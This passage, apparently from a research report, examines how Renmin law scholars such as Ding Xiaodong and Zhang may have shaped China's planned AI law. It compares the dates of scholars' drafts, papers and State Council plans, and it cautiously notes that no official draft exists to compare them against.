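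Ding may also advise the Communist Party in Beijing. On 20 August 2026 the city's party committee appointed a Wang Yi (王轶) as one of five legal advisers and a Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东) as one of 31 members of a wider advisory group, according to the *Beijing News* report *尹力为市委法律顾问颁发聘书并座谈* (2026). The report gives no affiliations, but both names match those of Renmin law professors, and such posts usually go to prominent legal scholars, so these are probably the same men. Yin Li, the city's party secretary, asked the advisers to promote legislation in emerging fields and help improve local regulations. The post would give Ding a way to influence Beijing's own rules on AI, but the committee does not draft national statutes.

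Li and Guo also contributed to official work, though it is uncertain whether either is a member of the institute. Li's article came out of a project for the Supreme People's Court on the liability of generative AI providers. The court can issue interpretations that bind lower courts, so such research could affect liability without a new statute. Guo's work on the 2018 white paper and the 2019 ethics report is the best-documented contribution to an official text, but neither document was legislation.

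Scholars also reach Chinese drafters through written comments and closed consultation meetings. Institute members may well have contributed in these ways, but this report has no record of a specific submission or meeting.

It is even harder to tell whether the institute's proposals affected the text of the AI law. *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a 2026 Legal 500 guide for lawyers, says the government had not published an official draft. Until it does, nobody outside the drafting process can compare the proposals with the bill.

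The academic drafts can be compared with the two 2024 papers, and the dates suggest that the papers were not a source for them. The scholars' draft encouraged insurance for AI products in March 2024, and Cheng recommended a safe harbour for AI services that May. Zhang's article appeared several months later, in the fifth of her journal's six issues for the year. The scholars' draft also had special provisions for nine uses of AI, including medicine and self-driving cars, before Ding published his case for regulating by scenario.

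Zhang's article may have influenced later versions. In April 2025, about half a year after it appeared, an updated academic proposal recommended a stronger safe harbour for generative AI providers, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025). But the proposal's drafters could just as easily have taken the idea from Cheng or from the existing rule for platforms.

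The State Council's 2026 plan also resembles what the two scholars wanted. It emphasizes healthy development, in line with Zhang's view, and includes separate laws for important uses, in line with Ding's. But Zhi and several people who wrote the scholars' draft have argued for much the same things, and the State Council's own 2017 plan already paired development with regulation.
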